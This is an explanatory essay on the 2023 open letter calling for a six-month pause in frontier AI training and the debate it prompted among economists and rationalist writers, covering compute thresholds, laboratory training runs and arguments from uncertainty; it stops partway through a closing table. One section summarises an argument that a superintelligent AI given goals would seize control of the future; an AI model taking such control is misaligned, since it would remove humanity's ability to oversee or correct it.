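# Economists, Rationalist Bloggers and the 2023 AI Pause Letter

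## What did the letter ask for, and who argued about it?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to keep powerful technologies from causing large-scale harm. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Economists who write blogs, above all Tyler Cowen, argued that a pause would do damage and achieve little. Writers from the rationalist community, above all Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, answered them. The community is a loose network around the website LessWrong and Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Its members like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs, and by 2023 they had been discussing the dangers of AI for well over a decade.

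The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could enforce a pause, what China would do during it, whether progress would leap ahead after it ended, and what would be lost by delaying. These questions have come up again. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies have since signed their own letter seeking the ability to pace development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it.

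### Why GPT-4 prompted it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. In the process, it learns to answer questions, write code and work through problems. OpenAI released it in March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT. The magazine Reason reported that GPT-4 outscored 90 percent of human test takers on the bar exam. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that it also earned top marks in Advanced Placement biology and macroeconomics, and that it could alter images by editing their source code, which nobody had programmed it to do. Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, wrote that they saw "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task.

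The speed of the releases worried people as much as the scores did. One of Aaronson's colleagues, a long-standing sceptic of AI doom, signed the letter because academics had only just written their papers on the safety of ChatGPT when GPT-4 made them obsolete, and he expected GPT-5 to do the same again. Within two weeks of releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had also added plug-ins to it. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #5* that one of them could connect to all of a user's accounts, including email.

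The letter quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they scaled up. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now."

### The request, clause by clause

The core of the letter is three sentences long, and nearly every phrase in them became a point of dispute.

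The letter asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" and set no maximum. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the rules and agencies it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer", but it hoped the companies would use the six months to begin coordinating. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought six months was a reasonable guess, since six weeks would accomplish nothing and nobody would agree to six years.

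The letter asked for a pause in "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the long and expensive stage in which a developer builds a model from data. Companies could go on selling and improving the models they already had, and all other AI research could continue. The drafters did not define "more powerful". When pressed, the institute proposed compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, as a stand-in for power, so that a pause might apply to every training run above some threshold. This is workable in principle, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret, so nobody outside the company could have set the threshold exactly at GPT-4's level.

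The pause also had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The letter gave no method of verification beyond a later request for "oversight and tracking" of capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system that governments had yet to build. It also did not name the key actors or mention China. The institute referred to "a very small pool of actors", and Mowshowitz estimated that at most four places could train anything beyond GPT-4 within the next six months.

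If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023), treated the whole letter as a proposal for government action and asked whether regulation of any field, even a simpler one, ever works so well. Mowshowitz objected that the pause was not a government programme and that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of the first step. He was right that the companies were to go first, but the letter did include government action as the fallback, so Cowen's reading had some basis in the text.

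The letter asked AI labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as precedent, but they require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker standard. The letter also said that nobody should develop powerful AI systems until we are "confident that their effects will be positive" and that we can manage the risks. A critic in Reason (2023) read this as demanding nearly perfect foresight. Mowshowitz welcomed the letter but also worried about this standard, which he thought was close to a de facto ban. He would have asked only for certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no threat to humanity's existence.

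The letter also asked policymakers for measures including a new regulator, watermarks for AI-made content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The drafters noted that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes. The institute later added the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after a voluntary halt.

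### Two kinds of worry in one letter

The drafters justified all this with four rhetorical questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? Existing systems could already spread propaganda and eliminate jobs. The last two questions concern existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Measures against job losses, such as a bigger labour ministry, would not address that risk. People who worry about it mostly want more work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

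Mowshowitz called this a conflation and was sure it was deliberate, because a halt to training was the one readily available step that would help prepare for either problem. The letter's first footnote also mixes the two, citing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on machines that escape human control, alongside the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which criticised language models for present harms. If the citation was meant to win over critics like Bender, it failed. She dismissed the letter and the institute's interest in the far future, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored the versions of each problem already hurting people.

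Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They were an unusually broad group that included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Aaronson remarked that many of them probably agreed with each other about little else.

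Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo lifted, and pranksters added people who had never signed to the list of signatories, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute halted the signing process and began to check names. Its page for the letter now gives a total of 31,810 signatures, more than 30,000 of which came in the first six months, by September 2023.

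### The disputants

Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia, directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank there, and writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. Cowen wrote the posts that drew replies. He had told an interviewer, in a passage that Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* reprints, that he had never been convinced AI would "rise up and destroy the world". Robin Hanson, a third George Mason economist, also opposed the letter. He saw little risk and argued that, in any case, only an indefinite pause could ensure safety. Adam Ozimek, a labour economist, objected to a pause to protect jobs, and Mowshowitz agreed that this would be a terrible reason for one. Noah Smith, an economist and newsletter writer, commented on Cowen rather than on the letter. Smith (2023) called Cowen's first essay "very good" but disagreed with one of its basic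 premises.

Among the rationalist writers, Alexander, a psychiatrist, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent. Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card player, had been writing about AI for less than two months when the letter appeared, but he soon covered it more thoroughly than anyone else. He expected the pause itself to do very little but supported it as practice in cooperation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and said so in TIME.

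Others belonged to neither camp. Aaronson, of the University of Texas, was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He held off signing until the signatories could answer four questions, one of which was "Why six months?" Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, thought the letter might do net harm and later warned that a pause could last indefinitely. Nora Belrose, of the open-source research group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would backfire, partly because alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on.

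The economists' and rationalists' blogs had a common history. Yudkowsky wrote on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed. Cowen had funded some alignment research through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In December 2022 he gave a talk at the University of St Andrews on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) records that members of the movement posted the transcript on their own forum. When the effective altruist Rob Wiblin interviewed Cowen for Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, Wiblin told him that they agreed on many points where other people did not, but disagreed about what to do in practice.

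Cowen and Alexander also shared a low opinion of regulators. Cowen asked sarcastically whether the pause would produce an agency "as good as the CDC". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander agreed that American society is very good at strangling innovation, and joked that it had finally met a problem that called for this talent. Both sides expected a regulator to be slow and obstructive, but they disagreed about whether AI was dangerous enough to make that welcome.

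### From March to September 2023

Cowen's opening essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), argued against slowing AI down on the ground that nobody can foresee where a radical technology will lead. It was published on 27 March and was not about the letter, which is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March. Over 1,100 people had signed by that night, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Yudkowsky's TIME article followed on 29 March.

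Within days, Mowshowitz went through Cowen's essay in *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* and then surveyed reactions to the letter, Alexander and Aaronson published their posts, and Cowen discussed the letter in "The permanent pause?". On 3 April, Cowen argued in a Bloomberg column, *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), that a slowdown would politicize AI, weaken national security and drive talent away from American companies. The same month, in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), he asked what allies such as Israel and Japan would do if America stopped. By then, Mowshowitz's weekly digest, *AI #6*, had an entry on Cowen and Alexander subtitled "A failure to communicate".

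The argument soon spread beyond the blogs. On 12 April the institute published policy recommendations to accompany the letter. In early May, the week the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning publicly about AI, the Free Press reprinted Cowen's essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. A second, much shorter statement followed on 30 May. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) contrasts it with the first letter. The signatories of the second statement, who included the head of OpenAI, warned only of extinction and did not ask for a pause.

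The six months ran out on 22 September, and no company or government had adopted the pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute pointed to hearings in Congress, meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. In the same release, Marcus said there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. By then the institute had changed its request and wanted companies to register large stocks of computing power and obtain licences before deploying powerful systems.

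That same month, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to campaign for a pause. It opened on 16 September with posts from Belrose, the policy researcher David Manheim, and Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy. Barnett was among those who posted later. West borrowed the format from Cato Unbound, a libertarian journal, but none of the economists was a named participant. Almost everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, though nobody argued for the immediate six-month pause the letter had requested.

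## What would a six-month pause have stopped?

No laboratory paused, so judging what a pause would have done means looking at what the laboratories were training between March and September 2023. Public records show one run, at Google, that would clearly have broken the limit. OpenAI, whose GPT-4 set the limit, had not yet begun training a successor.

### Where the line would have fallen

A company finds out whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4" by testing it after training, for example on writing code or passing exams. That is too late for a rule about whether to start training. Such a rule needs a quantity the company knows in advance, and compute is the natural choice because a developer has to decide beforehand how many chips to run and for how long. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for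 identifying models that deserve scrutiny, since it correlates with both capabilities and risks. Three days after the letter became public, the Future of Life Institute was already describing its request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4".

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for keeping GPT-4's size secret in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and it has stayed secretive since. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the company's models, describes the documentation of later models as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

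Outsiders therefore had to estimate GPT-4's training compute. In *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief published that April, the institute used an estimate of about eight times the compute of the next largest model and about seventy times that of GPT-3. The gap was so wide that a rough number would have been good enough in the spring of 2023, since any threshold near the estimate would have separated GPT-4's successors from nearly all other models.

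Compute becomes a worse stand-in for capability over time because developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations, and this happened quickly. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (2024), Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, listed the first four models to match or beat GPT-4. Epoch AI has estimated the compute used to train each.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (operations) |
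|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 15 February 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 26 February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection | 7 March 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

On these estimates, all four new models would have fallen below a compute threshold set at GPT-4's level. The figures are rough. Epoch AI inferred those for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus from the models' test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for Inflection-2.5 is firmer because its developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Belrose had warned of something similar in the September debate. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, she predicted that laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model,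 for example by building one with fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and using them more efficiently.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further and said in April 2023 that the era of giant models was over (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). If he had been right, a limit on model size would soon have had no effect. But companies built much larger models, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

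Governments adopted compute thresholds anyway. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for identifying models that pose "systemic risks". An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required registration above 10²⁶. *Keep the Future Human*, a later proposal for limits on AI, would cap training at 10²⁷. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above the European threshold, and its researchers concluded that regulators would have to either raise such thresholds over time or cope with many models. That is a serious problem for a permanent rule but a minor one for a six-month pause.

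Cowen raised a different problem on Marginal Revolution, asking what would happen to smaller experiments, such as those of a young company far from a working product or one developing good safety methods. He thought a six-month pause would hurt such firms and entrench the incumbents. But on any plausible reading, the limit could have affected only the incumbents, because the smaller firms were nowhere near GPT-4's scale and could have carried on as before.

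### Who could have crossed it

Mowshowitz, who counted at most four capable organisations, named them as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and, "eventually", Facebook in the notes to *Should we halt progress in AI?*, a podcast interview he gave after the letter. Facebook was only a possibility even then, and Anthropic looks doubtful too. That April TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch to investors. According to Slashdot's summary, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company wanted to build a model ten times more capable than the best of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over the next 18 months. Training at GPT-4's scale took thousands of specialised chips running for months. OpenAI and Google were the only organisations likely to break the limit before September.

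The list was soon out of date. Mistral and Inflection were not on it, and both had reached roughly GPT-4's level by about eleven months after the letter. At the end of 2024, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A pause at GPT-4's level would therefore have needed the consent of two to four companies in 2023, but of many more by the end of 2024.

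### What would have carried on

Mowshowitz expected the pause to have "very little impact on the pace of progress", because a laboratory has plenty to do besides its largest training runs. OpenAI could have kept gathering data, including from its users, fine-tuning GPT-4 (training it further on narrower sets of examples), improving its methods, and building plug-ins and business products. It could have used the chips meant for GPT-5 on GPT-4 instead. After six months, OpenAI would have trained GPT-5 with almost six months' more knowledge and got a better model than the one it had put off, "GPT-5.2 or what not".

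He told his interviewer that the pause would delay GPT-5's release by less than six months. OpenAI was already short of capacity to serve GPT-4, so it might not have been able to offer the public a larger model right away. The companies also would not have given up much profit, since they could still make a lot of money from their existing models.

Much of the near-term risk lay in this permitted work. Altman complained that the letter had left it out. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues". Mowshowitz partly agreed. He worried more about what people would attach to a model after training than about what it might do during training. He still thought training was the right place for a limit, because it is slow and expensive and needs specialised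 equipment, while a small rogue group could manage every other step.

Summing up the September debate in October 2023, Alexander reported that most people thought the pause would be "useless" because the companies needed more than six months of preliminary work before they could start their next big model. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for one or another of the positions it combined.

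Opponents of the letter also expected a pause to have little direct effect. Cowen wrote in his Bloomberg column that "a delay would accomplish very little". Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) quotes Bloomberg's editors, who thought six months "probably wouldn't do much to halt advances in AI". The editors saw little harm in a brief moratorium that made people think about safety, but they feared it would grow into a general opposition to progress.

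Mowshowitz argued that anyone who called the pause a disaster for progress was lying or had misunderstood the proposal or the state of the field, unless Mowshowitz himself had misunderstood. This charge mostly doesn't apply to Cowen, because the harm he described came from politics. He thought the announcement alone would attract regulators and Congress, and that politicians might then extend the delay indefinitely. One can believe that and also believe that six months without a large training run would change nothing. Cowen's prediction that talent would leave American companies is harder to reconcile with a pause that would have left nearly all of their researchers' work untouched.

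### What the laboratories were doing

On 13 April 2023, Altman told an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that respect, Gizmodo reported. He later repeated the denial under oath at a Senate hearing. Outsiders had only his word for it, but OpenAI's later announcement is consistent with it. On 28 May 2024, fourteen months after the letter and eight months after the proposed pause would have ended, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model".

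So the sceptics in Alexander's summary were right about OpenAI, with one possible exception. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. If OpenAI trained it that summer, whether it broke the limit would have depended on exactly where the limit was set.

They were wrong about Google, which said at its developer conference in May that Gemini, its next-generation model, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. If Google had honoured the pause, it would have had to stop that run partway through. The greatest setback would have been to Google, which was trying to catch up, though some critics had worried that OpenAI would lose its lead.

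For almost a year after GPT-4's release, nobody released a model that was clearly better. Willison still considered GPT-4 the undisputed leader in early February 2024. Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March, was the first model that close observers rated as clearly ahead of it, and later that month Claude 3 overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena for the first time. On the anniversary of GPT-4's release, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, predicted in a comment Willison reposted that the previous twelve months would prove to be the slowest for AI progress "for quite some time to come".

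The drafters had hoped for an "AI summer", in which society would enjoy the existing systems and adapt to them. To some extent this happened without a pause. The work that spread during those months was mostly product work that the pause would have allowed, and Albergotti (2023) found in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. The laboratories did not use the time to write the jointly agreed and independently audited safety protocols that the pause was meant to produce.

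### Practice for a later pause

Mowshowitz had expected most of this when he backed the letter. He valued the pause "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the precedent it would set. He argued that AI companies may one day need to stop together, when each would lose a lot by stopping. Each will stop only if it believes the others will, and he thought the lack of that belief was often the biggest barrier to coordination. Companies can build that trust by making and keeping an agreement while the stakes are still low. He credited the physicist Jess Riedel with the point that people who want coordination later should start while it still seems too early, because if they wait until it no longer does, they will be too late.

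Mowshowitz applied the same reasoning to safety testing. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model might pose a threat to humanity. He thought the test was close to worthless as protection, because the model OpenAI released was substantially more capable than the one the centre had examined, but he was glad of it as practice for tests that would matter.

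The historical model is the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which Riedel and the institute both cited. The institute credits the trust that came out of the meeting with speeding up biotechnology. The comparison is imperfect because the biologists were not companies competing for customers and investors. They also gave up experiments they could otherwise have run.

If OpenAI was not going to train GPT-5 for some time, Altman could have promised not to for six months and given up very little, and only a handful of other companies would have had to join. That made 2023 an unusually easy time to practise pausing. But when a company promises not to do something it had no plans to do, its competitors learn little about whether it will keep a promise that requires sacrifice. Google's response would have been the real test because it had a run in progress.

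Rehearsing too early may also do damage. Aschenbrenner thought that calling for a pause in 2023 was crying wolf and would weaken later alarms. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes a related case against bans on building data centres, arguing that attempts to halt AI will probably fail politically and make the climate for AI policy much worse. Mowshowitz said he too disliked "signaling games without substance", but thought a pause the companies actually carried out would have enough substance.

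Events since then count against the strongest version of the crying-wolf worry. The 2023 letter failed to bring about a pause, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have backed the recent letter from employees of the AI companies. This doesn't show that the first letter helped the later one, because the employees had three more years of AI progress to react to. Nor has anyone tested whether practice helps, since no company practised. If the companies now agree on a slower pace without having practised, that will be better evidence against Mowshowitz's argument than anything that happened in 2023.

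## Does deep uncertainty favour going ahead or stopping?

Even a pause that held back only one or two training runs might have been worthwhile if AI was dangerous enough. Cowen (2023) argued in his opening essay that nobody could know whether it was, and that this ignorance was no reason to slow down. Alexander and Mowshowitz agreed that the future was uncertain but denied that uncertainty made it safe.

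### Cowen's argument in steps

The essay is a blog post and looser than any summary of it, but the argument runs roughly like this.

1. Nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical new technology. People alive at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had no real idea what would follow, and the same goes for fire.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, so every specific forecast about it is unlikely to come true, including the forecast that it will wipe out humanity. Cowen called the right attitude "radical agnosticism".
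3. Two things have kept life stable for most living Americans: their country's dominance abroad and the absence of radical technological change. AI is about to end the second, and the first may go too. Nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
4. If upheaval is coming anyway, we should at least get something for it. AI could make intelligence more freely available, help against other threats to humanity's existence and prolong American power.
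5. Therefore "we should take the plunge".

The printing press is the essay's main example. Cowen granted that it had spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and suggested that it had some part in Europe's wars of religion, but he still thought anyone replaying world history would choose to have it. So he was relying on the record of earlier radical technologies, which frightened people but turned out well on balance, as well as on uncertainty about the future.

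He also had an explanation for why so many clever people disagreed with him. Because destroying things is easier than creating them, he argued, it is easier to describe a future that ends in destruction than one in which society adapts. He thought people therefore become gloomier the longer they argue about the far future, whether or not the gloom is justified.

Cowen departed from his own agnosticism when he wrote that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, that forecast is as unfounded as the forecast that AI will destroy us.

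### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, called the argument the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He wrote that he would normally try to build the best version of an opponent's case before answering it, but he couldn't work out what that was. He offered three guesses and rejected all of them.

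Perhaps Cowen meant that very few things could ever wipe out humanity, and that without strong evidence we should stay close to that low base rate (the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases). Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody knows what it will do or has a base rate for starships, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship is harmless. Any estimate from similar cases also depends on which cases one picks, and rationalist writers call arguing over that choice "reference class tennis". None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one in the human family tree about a dozen times, and the older one has died out, which suggests a risk near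 100 percent.

Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb from probability theory, puts the chance that something will happen next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past cases and s the number in which it happened. This gives 1/102, or about 1 percent, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93 percent, for the species. Neither figure deserves much trust. The species figure may be too high, because some older human species overlapped with their successors for a long time and none of them set out to build a replacement. The invention figure may be too low, because nobody would be around to compile the list if an invention had killed everyone. Even the lower figure, which supports Cowen's side, isn't negligible, since a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths.

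Perhaps, then, Cowen meant that the future could go in many ways and extinction is only one of them, which fits his remark that all the possibilities are distant. Alexander listed some things the aliens might want: to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If the list has a hundred equally likely entries, "the aliens kill all humans" gets 1 percent, and with two hundred it gets half that. But the probability then depends on how finely someone divides the harmless outcomes, not on anything about the aliens.

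Alexander's last guess was that Cowen wanted us to assume a danger doesn't exist until someone proves it does. Doctors reasoned this way at the start of the Covid pandemic. They found no studies on whether the new coronavirus could pass from person to person, and they told the public there was no evidence that it could, although they also had no evidence that it couldn't. Alexander argued that without proof, you have to make a best guess, usually from base rates, and be able to explain why you chose those base rates.

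Scott Alexander pointed out that his own best guess of a 33 percent chance of catastrophe left a 66 percent chance of avoiding it. He asked Cowen for a number, since a "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander took to be the typical AI researcher's estimate. The question was fair because those figures would justify very different policies.

Alexander overreached when he wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, so that anyone with a different figure needs a specific argument. A person could be equally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will make everyone rich, and whether it will fizzle out, and these can't all get 50 percent. As with the list of aliens, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Total uncertainty therefore justifies neither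 Cowen's low number nor even odds. Alexander didn't get his own 33 percent from this rule. He said that he had thought about the question a lot.

None of his three guesses covers Cowen's more interesting claim that arguing about the future makes people gloomier. If it is right, we should put less trust in the high estimates of people who have spent years on the subject. But that is a reason to have less confidence in any estimate, and Cowen needed a reason for a low one. He also described a bias in the other direction when he wrote that most of us are psychologically unable to imagine living through rapid historical change. People who can't imagine such change will probably underrate its dangers.

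### Doom as the default

Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about nearly every other technology. He thought almost all the inventions of the past 10,000 years had been good, and so were most of those that governments had held back. He took the same view of GPT-4. He disagreed with Cowen about AI more intelligent than people, because he did not regard such a system as only a tool.

He argues that if someone builds a system that is smarter and faster than people and can copy itself, somebody will give it a goal. In 2023 developers were already turning GPT models into agents, programs that take actions by themselves. Taking control of the future is a good way to ensure success at almost any ambitious goal. He concludes that a system able to take control will do so, and that there is no reason to expect its later actions to leave room for humans.

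Mowshowitz answered Cowen's agnosticism by arguing that each detailed story about how AI kills everyone may be improbable even if the outcome they share is probable. In the same way, a spectator who can't predict a single move by a chess grandmaster can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a novice. Mowshowitz also thought the example of fire supported his view. An observer at the time could not have foreseen steam engines, but might well have foreseen that humans would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. He thought the Greeks had made roughly this prediction in the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods did not want humans to have fire because humans would then displace them.

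Mowshowitz's reply goes further than Alexander's, which showed only that Cowen's reasoning didn't support a low estimate. Mowshowitz gave a reason to hold a high one, but it depends on the premise that developers will be unable to control what they build, which people who expect alignment to succeed reject. He also claimed that a true agnostic ought to be a pessimist, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain nothing that we would value. This is reference class tennis again. Developers train AI systems on human writing and select for behaviour they like, rather than drawing minds at random from all possible ones, though that may or may not be enough to produce something we would value.

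He objected to treating a 50 percent risk as undefined and therefore as almost nothing. He did not claim certainty or think a high risk settled what to do. He allowed that there might be no way out of a race with China, and that America might then have to go ahead "with heavy hearts".

### No way to stand still

Cowen was right that nobody can predict the effects of AI in detail, but wrong to infer from this that the risk is small. His claim that "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table" doesn't depend on that inference, and somebody who shared Alexander's estimate of the danger could still accept it. Mowshowitz partly accepted the claim. He agreed that AI would keep advancing and had no hope of preventing GPT-5.

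He disputed the history behind the claim. In his lifetime, people had gone from rotary telephones to living mostly on the internet, and in March 2020 everyday life had changed more abruptly than at any other time he could think of. Smith rejected that history too, because he thought radical technological change had been under way for more than a decade. If they are right, Americans had already left Cowen's bubble "outside of history" without coming to much harm, and a future without advanced AI looks less like the fruitless chaos Cowen feared.

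Events have supported Cowen's prediction that the calm would end. In September 2026 his co-blogger Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reposted an entry by Aaronson, who thought the Singularity had already started, though it was "wildly unevenly distributed". The Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world faster than people can follow. Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need him to prove another theorem. He thought that if we sent the past few weeks' news back twenty years, it would obviously look like the beginning of a Singularity.

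But AI caused the upheaval that Aaronson described. Cowen named AI as the technology about to end the calm, and mentioned biomedicine only as another possibility. He can treat the upheaval as inevitable only if other people were going to build AI regardless, and he believed they were. He expected China to press on, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement when governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization. Apart from his worry about American power, then, the claim that we can't stand still depends on the claim that nobody can stop AI.

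Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replied that we will all face the uncertainty anyway. Mowshowitz answered that if he had to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety first. Even if Cowen was right, it would not follow that we should develop AI at full speed. His point rules out stopping for ever, which the letter had not asked for, but it does not rule out waiting six months.

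Cowen is still right that waiting carries risks too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nuclear war, engineered plagues and similar dangers together have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization each year. Suppose also, very generously to Cowen, that advanced AI would remove this danger completely on the day it arrived. A six-month delay then adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. If the risk from AI itself is 33 percent, as Alexander estimated, the pause has to cut that risk by more than one part in 660 to lower the overall risk. If the AI risk is 1 percent, the pause has to cut it by more than a twentieth. This calculation ignores the ordinary benefits of AI that a pause would delay. On Alexander's estimate, almost any useful safety work during the pause would be enough, but there would have to be some, and even Mowshowitz expected little direct effect from these particular six months.

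### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this thin, the decision depends heavily on who has to produce it. The Future of Life Institute letter put that burden on developers. It demanded "well justified" confidence that a system's effects would be good, and more confidence the larger the possible effects. The most powerful systems, which people know least about, would therefore have to meet the highest standard.

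Aaronson asked the signatories whether their reasoning wouldn't have applied equally to the printing press, radio, airplanes and the internet. He also asked when they would know it was safe to resume, and why the precautionary principle, which requires showing that a thing is safe before using it, wouldn't apply for ever. Mowshowitz answered that his reasons did not apply to the printing press, since no press could take over from its makers. But he conceded that the letter's worries about propaganda and jobs would have counted against some older inventions.

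He feared a de facto ban because he thought nobody could ever be confident that a new technology with wide effects on society would do more good than harm. He considered this requirement even more burdensome than the standards American regulators apply to medicines and nuclear power. Cowen's history supports him. Nobody in the fifteenth century could have been confident that printing would do more good than harm, especially with the wars of religion to come, so the letter's rule would have stopped the press. Cowen's case from uncertainty is a good objection to this rule, though it is not evidence that AI is safe.

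Mowshowitz preferred to require certainty that a new system posed no threat to humanity's existence, which sounds as strict as the letter's rule. In reply to Aaronson, he relaxed this to an acceptably low risk, backed by robust checks showing that the system was nowhere near the dangerous thresholds. He also proposed that companies publish risk assessments before releasing a system. GPT-5 would probably have passed his test, because he doubted that a model of that generation would threaten humanity. Yudkowsky's allies had a much stricter standard. Aaronson summarised their view as holding that it would be safe to continue only when we understood AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they wouldn't do anything bad.

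Unlike the letter, Cowen put the burden of proof on people who think AI will destroy humanity. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, they need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. His rule and the letter's lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear.

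| State of the evidence | The letter: build only when confident of good effects | Cowen: restrict only on a convincing case of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of safety | Build | Build |
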